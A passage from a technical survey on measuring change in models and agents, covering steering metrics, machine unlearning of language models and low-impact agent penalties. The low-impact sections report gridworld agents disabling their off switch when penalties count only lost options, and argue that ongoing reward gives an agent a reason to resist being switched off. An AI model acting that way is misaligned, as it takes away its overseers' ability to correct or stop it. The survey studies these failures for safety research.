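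Researchers also have to choose which prompts to use, because G describes sensitivity at only one activation in one text. A direction that has little effect on the predictions there may have a large effect elsewhere. Averaging over more prompts helps, but an average can still hide a large change on a few of them.

The other obstacle is the extra computation, which adding a fixed vector doesn't require. For an 8B model, computing J exactly would take thousands of passes through part of the network at every step. FishBack's approximation keeps only the 1,000 most likely tokens and 50 directions. It still takes the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes to prepare for each text, plus about two for each of 30 steps.

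Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, train a small network to approximate the output distances instead. This requires choosing a short list of output tokens, such as the seven days of the week. Steering with this network kept the model's predictions closer to natural ones than simpler methods did for weekdays and months, but not for letters or ages, where the lists were longer.

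### The case for measuring activations

Distances based on activations avoid much of this work. A designer needs only a sample of text to compute a covariance matrix, and can reuse it for every intervention at the same layer. COAST and most knowledge editors work this way.

The argument from arbitrary coordinates also rules out only some of these distances. It applies to Euclidean length and to COAST, which fixes the length of each activation, but not to the Mahalanobis norm, because the inverse covariance changes with the coordinates and exactly cancels their effect. ROME's edit and LEACE's erasure also use an inverse of this kind, and an invertible linear change of coordinates for the activations they act on doesn't affect either one. To prefer the Fisher metric to these methods, a designer needs the separate premise that only the chosen outputs matter.

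A model may store information that hardly affects the next token but matters several sentences later. The Fisher metric for the next token gives almost no weight to erasing this information, so it can be a poor measure of change for some purposes. A distance based on activations counts the erasure, and no one has to specify when the information will be used.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses an inner product derived from a model's internal representations to judge whether its features are distinguishable. The paper applies it to both image generators and language models, without choosing any output to protect. It doesn't use the inner product to limit side effects, but the inner product suits questions about what a model represents rather than what it is about to output.

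Covariance, however, is a poor guide to the model's predictions because it doesn't measure how the output responds to changes in the activation. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) compared two replacements for a middle-layer activation, one that kept only the directions with the highest Fisher sensitivity and one that kept only the rest. In seven models with at least a billion parameters, the KL divergences they caused differed by a factor of 52 to 509.

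## Measuring distance from a model that never saw the data: unlearning

Researchers can measure an unlearned model's distance from the original model, as the methods so far do, or from a model retrained without the data. The retrained model is available only after the training that unlearning is meant to avoid. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that the aim is not to move as far as possible from the original model.

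The two baselines differ even for a model with a single weight θ that predicts θ for every example. Suppose training minimises the squared error on nine examples to retain, each with value 0, and one example to forget, with value 10. The original model predicts 1, the mean of all ten values, and the model retrained on the nine alone predicts 0. A method that keeps the original model's predictions on the retained examples unchanged must leave θ at 1, so it unlearns nothing.

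Many methods go further than retraining and train the model to be wrong about the forget set. Suppose a developer minimises the squared error on the nine retained examples minus ρ times the squared error on the forgotten one. The solution is θ = −10ρ/(9 − ρ), which is −1.25 for ρ = 1. This model is more wrong about the forgotten example than the retrained model is, so it does better on a test that only rewards forgetting. But it is 1.25 away from the retrained model, which is farther than the original model's distance of 1. Setting ρ to 0 drops the forgotten example from the objective and gives exactly the retrained model.

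Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive the general version for linear regression. On any set of inputs, the retrained model's outputs differ from the original's by

> (1/n) K e,

where n is the number of training examples and e lists the original model's errors on the forget set. The matrix K measures how far the inputs and the forgotten examples rely on the same weights, after allowing for the retained data. Unless the product is zero, retraining changes the outputs on other data too, and someone who measures from the original model would count those changes as side effects.

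Something similar happens in language models. The TOFU benchmark consists of questions and answers about made-up authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn some. Retraining without those authors takes little enough compute to provide a real baseline. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) scores answers by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The retrained model still scored 0.41 on the authors it never saw, because a wrong answer can share many words with the right one. SOUL, an earlier method, removed abilities that the retrained model kept. Its model scored 0.02 and, in the paper's examples, replied with strings of unrelated characters.

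### Exact, approximate and certified

Training involves randomness, for example in the initial weights, so retraining gives a distribution of possible models. Yoon and colleagues call unlearning exact if the models it produces have that distribution. For approximate unlearning, the distance between the two distributions must not exceed a tolerance τ, and a developer chooses both τ and how to measure the distance. The distance can compare weights or behaviour.

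Certified unlearning, also known as certified removal, limits probability ratios. For every set T of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model lies in T must be at most

> e^ε × (the probability that the retrained model lies in T) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.5, neither probability can exceed 1.65 times the other by more than δ.

Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, describe the usual way to get such a certificate. A proof first bounds the Euclidean distance between the unlearned and retrained weights by some number Δ. The developer then adds random Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of at least

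> Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 9.7Δ. In a model with a million weights, the total noise would have a length of about 9,700Δ, so the certified model usually lies much further from the retrained weights than it did before the noise. The certificate guarantees that the two models are hard to tell apart, provided the retrained model receives the same noise, but not that their weights are close.

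A loose bound therefore reduces accuracy. Guo and Cao point out that real deletion requests cluster, for example by country or topic, so the retained data no longer resemble the original data. This shift loosens the standard bound on Δ, so the method adds too much noise. They replace the method's single large step with several short ones, each small enough for a quadratic approximation of the loss to hold.

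Unlearning methods for language models rarely provide certificates. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) consider certificates impractical for models whose training loss isn't convex.

### Weights, outputs and membership tests

The argument for measuring distance between weights is that they determine everything else about a model. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) called the Euclidean distance between the unlearned and retrained weights the verification error. They proposed minimising it because, under some assumptions about the randomness of training, a bound on it also bounds many other measures. They also derived a proxy for it that doesn't require the retrained model.

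But identical outputs don't imply identical weights. If two hidden units in a network swap places, along with all their connections, every output stays the same, though the weights may change a lot. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) rejects weight distance partly for this reason. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) adds that changing only the order of the training batches can lead to different weights.

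In *Deep Unlearn* (2024), Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues measured this distance for 18 unlearning methods on image classifiers. The unlearned models ended up at similar distances from the retrained weights, and no method consistently came close, but the models' performance varied widely. Part of the reason may be that the researchers tuned weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training, separately for each method. Ranking the methods by weight distance would have given little indication of which ones worked. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for evaluating image unlearning, still includes this measure.

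Comparing outputs avoids the problem of swapped units. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* averages, over test inputs, the KL divergence from the retrained model's predictions to the unlearned model's. A simpler measure is the difference between the two models' accuracies or losses, but it can be small even when their predictions differ a lot.

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to forget one handwritten digit. Four gradient-based methods had zero accuracy and nearly the same loss on that digit, between 4.37 and 4.40. But the typical distance between their logits and the retrained model's logits ranged from 0.009 for SimNPO to 0.509 for a method that projects its updates.

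SimNPO came so close because its forget term had shrunk to almost nothing, leaving only ordinary training on the other nine digits. This is the ρ = 0 case of the one-weight example. Zhao and colleagues also trained their reference model onwards from the original weights, not from scratch, which probably favours such a method.

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. In the basic version that Cadet and colleagues used, a classifier tries to distinguish the model's losses on the forget set from its losses on unseen data. If it is right only half the time, it has found no difference. A stronger version compares the model's outputs for each example with those of many other models, some of which were trained without that example.

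Attacks don't need the model's weights, and the basic version doesn't need a retrained model either, but they are imprecise. Thudi and colleagues note that an attack can wrongly flag an example that the retrained model never saw. Lowering the attack's score for that example then moves the unlearned model away from the retrained baseline. Cadet and colleagues acknowledge that a method that passes one attack may still fail a better one found later.

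### The order of training

Modern language models learn in stages, such as general text first and safety training later. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, therefore cannot match the retrained baseline.

Their theorem concerns two linear models trained on the same data in different orders. Both then unlearn by gradient ascent, which takes repeated steps that raise the loss on the forget set. If X holds the k forgotten inputs and η is the step size, each step multiplies the difference between the two models' weights by

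> I + (2η/k) X'X.

The part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set therefore grows exponentially, and so does the gap between the models' predictions on general test data. Eventually at least one of the models must be far from any single retrained model.

In the one-weight example with η = 0.01, each step of gradient ascent multiplies the model's distance from the forgotten value, 10, by 1.02. Suppose one training order left the model at 1 and another left it at 1.2. The first model passes the retrained value of 0 after about 5.3 steps and the second after about 6.5, and both are below −50 after 100 steps. Gradient ascent that runs long enough ruins any model, whatever its history. The useful part of the result is therefore that the right time to stop depends on the training order, which a local method has no access to.

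In experiments on this more practical case, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, varying only where the safety data came in the training order, and then made the models unlearn that data. In the 8B Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 if the safety data had come first and by 2.9 if it had come last. The drop in GSM8K accuracy varied by more than 20 points across training orders.

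Yu and colleagues didn't measure how far these models were from a retrained one, so the experiments establish only that the outcome depends on history. The experiments also exclude methods that use the retain set or offer certificates. Most of the methods below use a retain set, so whether they can reach the baseline is still open.

### How methods for language models limit the change

Most of these methods minimise a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss. Gradient ascent has no lower limit on its forget loss, so the model can keep getting worse indefinitely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) bounds this loss by measuring the probability of the forgotten answers relative to the original model, while SimNPO removes the comparison with the original model.

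The two common forms of retain loss imply different baselines. One continues ordinary training on the retained text, which pulls the model towards what retraining would learn. The other penalises KL divergence from the original model's predictions on that text. In the one-weight example, the first pulls θ towards 0 and the second towards 1. The difference should be slight when the forget set is small and has little in common with the retained data.

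Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's activations on the forget set while keeping activations on the retain set close to the originals in Euclidean distance. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) steers the model towards harmless, coherent answers on the forget set and penalises KL divergence from the original model elsewhere.

McKinney and colleagues build the KL limit into each step instead of adding it as a penalty. Let g be the gradient of the forget loss with respect to the weights, and let G be the Fisher metric of the model's predictions, carried back to the weights and averaged over the retain set. The change that raises the forget loss most within a small, fixed KL limit points along

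> G⁻¹g.

This Gauss-Newton step is the single-goal formula again, with G as the weighting matrix and g in place of q.

The same direction approximates retraining. At the end of the original training, the gradients of the retain loss and the forget loss cancel, so removing the forget set leaves a retain gradient of −g. A standard Newton step to lower the retain loss is then H⁻¹g, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. In the one-weight example, this step is −9/9 = −1 and takes the model from 1 to 0, the retrained value. Because G is a common approximation to H, the smallest change from the original model and the move towards the retrained one have roughly the same direction, and the two baselines differ mainly in how far the model should move. For neural networks, this argument holds only locally. It also requires the retain set to be the rest of the training data, not a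 stand-in for it.

For a large model, G would have billions of rows, so K-FADE treats each weight matrix separately and approximates its part of G from two smaller matrices. One averages aa' over the layer's inputs a, like the matrix C in knowledge editing. The other averages the same product for the gradients at the layer's output, which adds the information about the model's predictions that C lacks. Simpler approximations that ignore interactions between weights did much worse. K-FADE also needs damping, which again introduces a penalty on raw weight distance.

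### K-FADE against RMU and ELM

McKinney and colleagues compared the three methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They measured side effects as the average per-token KL divergence from the original model, Zephyr-7B, on 30,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | KL on Alpaca (nats per token) |
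|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

All three methods reduce the hazardous scores to a similar level, so the last column compares them fairly directly. The paper reports that K-FADE's mean divergence is 40% lower than RMU's, while the rounded figures in the table give 45%. RMU and K-FADE score nearly the same on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, so a benchmark that measures only correct answers would have missed most of this difference.

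K-FADE limits KL divergence, which is also what the test measures, so it has an advantage over RMU. However, K-FADE didn't use the Alpaca instructions to fit G. ELM also penalises KL divergence and still changed the predictions most, so the choice of distance can't be the whole explanation. K-FADE estimates the effect of each step over thousands of retained passages, whereas a penalty relies on small batches. ELM also trains for coherent answers on the forget set, which the other two don't.

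The averages don't show how differently the three methods spread their changes across the instructions. ELM shifted the predictions slightly on nearly all of them. RMU left most of them alone and changed a few radically. K-FADE badly affected a similar group of texts but changed the rest less than RMU did. For RMU and K-FADE, the worst cases were mostly texts that mentioned viruses, hacking or cybersecurity, and the models produced gibberish on them. ELM's model had become worse at programming and could give irrelevant replies to simple C programs.

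TOFU provides a retrained model to compare with, which WMDP does not. Its forget quality score is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models favour correct answers over wrong ones to the same degree. A high score means the test found no difference. After unlearning 10% of the authors with one step, K-FADE scored 0.85 and SimNPO 0.02.

The unlearned model was still far from the retrained one in other ways. On the authors it should have remembered, its ROUGE score was 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. In one example, after a smaller deletion, it answered a question about a forgotten author's genre by repeating her first name, while the retrained model fluently named the wrong genre. The forget quality test uses only certain probabilities on the forget set, so it detected neither problem.

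### Bounded and reversed divergences

The choice of divergence also affects training itself. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

> JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The unlearning method JensUn uses this divergence twice. On the forget set, JensUn uses it to move the model's answers towards the string "No idea", and on the retain set, to keep the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

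The advantage they claim comes at the start of training. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The total size of the forget loss's gradient on the logits is

> 2(1 − q) for KL divergence, and q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) for Jensen-Shannon.

If q is 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. At the start of training, the retain loss has no gradient because the model still matches the original perfectly. With KL divergence, the forget loss therefore has a large gradient and nothing to counteract it. In the experiment, this lowered the quality of the model's general answers early on, and further training didn't restore it. With Jensen-Shannon, the two gradients stayed roughly balanced and the quality didn't drop. Using KL divergence with a small weight on the forget loss at first might give some of the same benefit.

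In *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), Garber and Tirer treat a vanishing gradient as a fault. They study masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden tokens in any order. An earlier method, MDU, trains the model's answers on the forget set towards an anchor, the original model's predictions with the question hidden. MDU minimises KL(model‖anchor), while their method, EMDU, minimises KL(anchor‖model).

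Suppose the model gives a memorised token 99.9% probability and one other token 0.1%, while the anchor gives each 50%. The gradient on the memorised token's logit is about 0.007 in MDU's direction and 0.499 in EMDU's. Both divergences are zero at the same predictions, so the direction would hardly matter if training always reached those predictions.

In practice it didn't. At the start, the model LLaDA-8B gave more than 90% probability to the correct token at 92.2% of the positions tested in TOFU's forget set. After nine epochs, with all other settings the same, this share had fallen to 35.5% with MDU's direction and 8.5% with EMDU's. Both figures had levelled off by then.

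Reversing the direction also reduced some side effects. With this change alone, MDU's ROUGE score on retained authors rose from 0.47 to 0.64 in LLaDA-8B and from 0.39 to 0.51 in Dream-7B. But in Dream-7B, the score on world facts fell from 0.67 to 0.46. EMDU also removes the whole answer from the anchor's input, which otherwise includes parts of it. With both changes, the score on retained authors was 0.80 in LLaDA-8B and 0.86 in Dream-7B, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 before unlearning.

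JensUn and EMDU seem to draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same mathematics. When a confident model gives refusal tokens very little probability, the gradients of both the Jensen-Shannon loss and MDU's loss shrink almost in proportion to the probability left over. In JensUn, this protects the model's other abilities and training still succeeds, whereas in MDU training stalls. After JensUn training, a Llama model had 0% accuracy on a set of little-known facts, even though a correct answer to any rewording of a question counted as a failure to forget. The two studies use different kinds of model, targets and retain losses, so they don't show which of these differences matters.

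Neither method is designed to match the retrained model. After EMDU, LLaDA-8B gave empty replies to 71.8% of the questions about the authors to be forgotten, and Dream-7B to 99.0%. Garber and Tirer regard an empty reply as safer than a fluent wrong answer, but a retrained model often gives fluent wrong answers.

### The dispute over the word

Most of these methods aren't unlearning by Yoon and colleagues' definition. They propose calling gradient ascent and NPO "suppression", methods such as RMU that scramble activations "obfuscation", and training a model to refuse "alignment".

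Their main argument concerns abilities that extend beyond the examples to be forgotten. Suppose a company trains a model on someone else's worked mathematics solutions without permission and must later unlearn them. A model that refuses to solve those problems passes a test based on them, but it may keep the general skill it gained from the solutions. Comparing it with a model retrained without the solutions shows whether it should have that skill. By this standard, K-FADE's evaluation on TOFU is a test of unlearning, but its evaluation on WMDP is not, because WMDP targets a subject rather than a specified part of the training data.

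McKinney and colleagues use "unlearning" for both suppression and deletion but state the two goals separately. They argue that developers often don't know which documents gave a model a dangerous ability, in which case they can't, even in principle, retrain a model without those documents as a baseline. This is a good reason to want suppression, though it doesn't explain why suppression should share a name with deletion. They also agree with part of the criticism, and describe pushing a model towards random guessing on WMDP as a poor proxy for the quality of unlearning.

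Prenkaj and colleagues use the word even more broadly. Their method leaves every original weight unchanged and adds small router networks that turn down selected neurons when the input resembles the forget set. On TOFU, the resulting model did not differ significantly from the retrained model on the statistical test. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, adversarial questions recovered much less of the targeted knowledge than with the best rival method (a score of 0.052, against 0.250), and Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is "gone".

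Yoon and colleagues count changes made at run time as external filters. But their definition allows distance to be measured by behaviour, so a model with routers could meet it if it behaved like the retrained model across a broad enough range of prompts. The TOFU test covers far too narrow a range to show this. Whether behaviour is the right thing to compare depends on who has the model. A user of a hosted chatbot sees only its behaviour, but anyone who holds the files can delete the routers and recover the original model.

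## Measuring change in what can still be reached: low-impact agents

An agent can do a great deal of damage while its weights and predictions stay the same, so distances between models can't measure that damage. The main alternative is to compare what the agent or its users can still do after it acts. On this view, a broken vase matters because nobody can use it again, and the size of a change depends on how many options it destroys.

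The idea of a low-impact agent owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) cites his strawberry problem, which is to make an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and do nothing else. The hope is that "nothing else" is easier to specify than everything people care about.

If we measure an agent's impact by counting the variables it changes, every plan gets the same penalty, because any action eventually disturbs particles everywhere. The penalty then has no influence on which plan the agent picks.

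Measuring impact by adding up how far things move isn't much better. Naiff and Goel retell Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would displace far less mass, so by this measure it would be a trivial change in comparison.

Armstrong and Levinstein instead use their long list of unrelated variables to sort possible worlds into cells, so that two worlds share a cell if every variable has the same value in both. They then compare the probabilities of the cells with and without the AI. To give "without" a definite probability, they imagine that the signal to switch the AI on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X means that the signal arrives, one of their penalties is

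> max over cells V of | P(V | X) − P(V | not X) |.

Using probabilities handles some chaotic effects. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election. The effect is enormous, but nobody could have predicted it, so the probabilities hardly change and the penalty stays small. KL divergence is no use for comparing the full, unsorted worlds, because it is infinite when the signal arrives in every world in one set and in no world in the other.

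The maximum has the opposite weakness, because it can give a tiny penalty to a complete change. Suppose probability is spread evenly over a billion cells without the AI, and over a billion different cells with it. The penalty is one in a billion, even though the two distributions don't overlap. Adding up the differences would avoid this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula.

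### Which world to compare with

Krakovna and colleagues turned the idea into something that an agent could learn from in 2018. At each step the agent receives

> r − β d(s; s'),

where r is the task reward, s is the current state, s' is the baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the state in which the agent began.
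- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

A starting-state baseline can make an agent meddle. In the sushi test, a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent has to reach an unrelated square. The sushi was there at the start, so the agent is penalized if the customer eats it, and can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The inaction baseline removes the incentive, because the customer would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

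The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. In the vase test, a belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Once the agent has its reward, it can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the rescue only once, at the step that earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

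### Three measures of lost options

All three measures in the experiments start from what an agent could do if it tried. The reachability of a state x from a state s is

> reach(s, x) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to x, the maximum is over all policies, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97. With γ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting there.

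Unreachability asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline:

> 1 − reach(s, s').

Relative reachability averages the loss over every state x in the set of states S:

> (1/|S|) Σ max( reach(s', x) − reach(s, x), 0 ).

Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of m reward functions. If V_r(s) is the most reward that the agent could still obtain from s under the function r, the measure is

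> (1/m) Σ | V_r(s') − V_r(s) |.

A third test, the box test, distinguishes unreachability from the other two measures. A box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. On both routes, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Unreachability is therefore 1 either way, so the agent takes the shorter route.

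The table lists the tests that each pairing failed.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, if discounted or if gains also count | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase, in most runs | None |

Discounting matters in the vase test because it makes the broken-vase state slightly less reachable while the vase is intact. If breaking the vase takes three steps, that state has a reachability of 0.97 instead of 1, and the agent can remove the small penalty for this difference by breaking the vase. Without discounting, relative reachability passes the test as long as it counts only losses of reachability.

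Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty never varies.

Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty and test, using a score for the designer's true preferences that was hidden from the agent. A real designer would not have this score. The failures are therefore more informative than the passes, because they occurred even with the best β tried.

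### What the tenth vase costs

The measures also differ in how fast the penalty grows with the damage. Suppose a room holds n vases, the agent can break any of them but repair none, and there is no discounting. A state records which vases are intact, so there are 2ⁿ states, all reachable while every vase is whole. Once the agent has broken k vases, it can reach only the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states in which those k are broken.

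Unreachability is then 1 for any k above zero. Relative reachability is the share of states lost, (2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ)/2ⁿ, which equals 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. For attainable utility, take one reward function per vase, with a value of 1 if that vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The measure is then k/n. With ten vases:

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.1 |
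| 2 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

Breaking the tenth vase adds 0.1 to the penalty under attainable utility and about 0.001 under relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability so that breaking a hundred vases would be penalized more than breaking one. It is, but after the first few vases, the penalty grows almost as little with each additional vase as it does under unreachability.

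This could cause trouble when the task requires irreversible changes. If a cook has to break nine eggs, and each egg counts as much as a vase, breaking a vase afterwards adds 0.001 to the penalty instead of 0.5. β would have to be 512 times larger to deter this as strongly as before, and the agent might then refuse to break the first egg.

The difference comes from the weights and has little to do with reachability itself. If every state has a weight, and the weights add up to 1, the penalty can be the total weight of the states that the agent can no longer reach. Putting all the weight on the starting state gives the unreachability penalty. Equal weights on all states give a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If the weight is shared equally among the n states in which exactly one vase survives, the penalty is k/n, the same as for attainable utility.

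These weights set how much each kind of change counts, as a weighting matrix does for activations. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning them from human feedback, since people care far more about reaching some states than others.

### Gains in power

Relative reachability, as defined above, counts only losses, while attainable utility also counts gains. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a blog post that makes the case for attainable utility, argues that gains need a penalty too. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so an agent that secures them gets better at pursuing nearly all of the reward functions at once, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize it for this.

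Suppose someone will switch an agent off with probability 0.9 unless it disables its off switch. A reward is worth 1 to the agent if it stays on and 0 if it doesn't. The attainable utility is then 0.1 if the agent does nothing and 1 if it disables the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch is 0.9 if it counts all changes in attainable utility, but 0 if it counts only losses.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a test of this kind. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility when these measures counted only losses, but under neither when they counted all changes. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every measure, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible.

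Penalising gains also penalises improvements that people would welcome. In the vase test, it made offsetting worse because rescuing the vase then always counts as a change, even without discounting. Some penalty is hard to avoid if the set of reward functions is wide enough. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that an agent can't change how well it can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, without also changing how well it could achieve some other goal.

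### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Computing relative reachability exactly requires working out how to get from every state to every other, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test world and concluded that both reachability and attainable utility needed more research before they could work in such a world.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tried attainable utility in SafeLife, an environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, which it can ruin just by walking past. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent.

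Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces the task reward with

> R(s, a) − (λ/m) Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could obtain under the i-th auxiliary reward if it took action a now, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. Turner and colleagues used only one auxiliary reward, which was learned rather than designed by hand. They let the agent wander at random, trained a network to compress each view of the world into a single number, and used that number as the reward.

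The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells, easy | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with random yellow cells | 39% | 111% |

They also tested a simple distance that penalises every cell that differs from its starting value. It did well on side effects in the three static tasks and beat AUP in two of them, though it earned less reward. The good side-effect results aren't surprising, because in a static world the penalty is nearly the same as the side-effect score. In the task with random yellow cells, the world changes by itself, and the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. The starting-state baseline had failed in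 the sushi test for a similar reason.

It is still not entirely clear why a single arbitrary reward works. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most reward functions together, so any one of them can stand in for the rest. Their results support this only in part. When they replaced the trained network with a random projection of the view, side effects fell by 48% in the task with yellow cells but only slightly in the others. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the strength of the penalty, λ, which was 0.1 by default. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

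### Keeping future tasks possible

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people will want other things done in the same place later. They give the agent a bonus for every state that a later task might require it to reach. If reaching that state would take n steps from where the agent stops, the bonus is γⁿ times the probability of that task.

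The bonus alone gives the agent a reason to interfere again, since taking the customer's sushi keeps every sushi-related task open. The paper defines an incentive to interfere as a case where an agent with no task reward could earn more by departing from the baseline policy. Suppose a world has two states, and the default course leads irreversibly from the first to the second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent does better by blocking the transition unless the second state is at least a hundred times as likely as the first to be the future goal.

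The remedy is a hypothetical reference agent, which follows the baseline policy and then attempts the same future task. The real agent gets its bonus only when both have reached the goal, so the bonus becomes

> γ^max(n, n'),

where n' is the number of steps the reference agent needs. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline world, n' is infinite and saving the sushi earns nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes interference in worlds without randomness. They also show that in such worlds the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it should have the same weaknesses, including the small penalty for breaking a tenth vase and the lack of any penalty for gaining power.

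In every test where exact calculation was feasible, the agent using it avoided both interference and side effects. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In the largest test, an agent with the approximate bonus caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty. In the sushi test, using the reference agent reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

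### The open door

The same paper gives up the stepwise baseline because of how that baseline treats delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the fall is part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate doing nothing from both states and compare the results. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent could then never plan a sequence of actions properly. For instance, when it simulates a jump, it can't prepare to land.

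Even with the simulation, the penalty fails to prevent some side effects. Suppose an agent has to go to a shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The ordinary inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house where the door never opened, which gives the agent a reason to close it.

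Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, so offsetting can't always be bad. Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that she no longer favours the stepwise baseline, and that the task reward could be used to prevent harmful offsetting. In the vase test, for example, the designer could reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact instead of rewarding it once for the rescue.

Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also outweigh real side effects. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They would prefer a baseline that protects the consequences of the goal, such as a cured patient's longer life, while letting the agent undo the steps it took to get there. This would require a causal model of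 the task, and even then they can say how it would work only for tasks with a definite goal state.

### Objections to the measures

Relative reachability depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. In the vase calculation, any irreversible yes-or-no change halves the number of reachable states. If the description also records whether each crumb on the table remains, permanently losing a crumb carries the same penalty as losing a vase. After ten crumbs are lost, losing the first vase adds only 0.0005 to the penalty.

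Attainable utility doesn't need a list of states, because its reward functions can depend directly on what the agent observes. *Towards a New Impact Measure* conjectures that for advanced agents a random set of reward functions would be enough. But the random projection in SafeLife did noticeably worse than the trained network in three of the four tasks, so the choice of rewards probably matters, at least for simpler agents.

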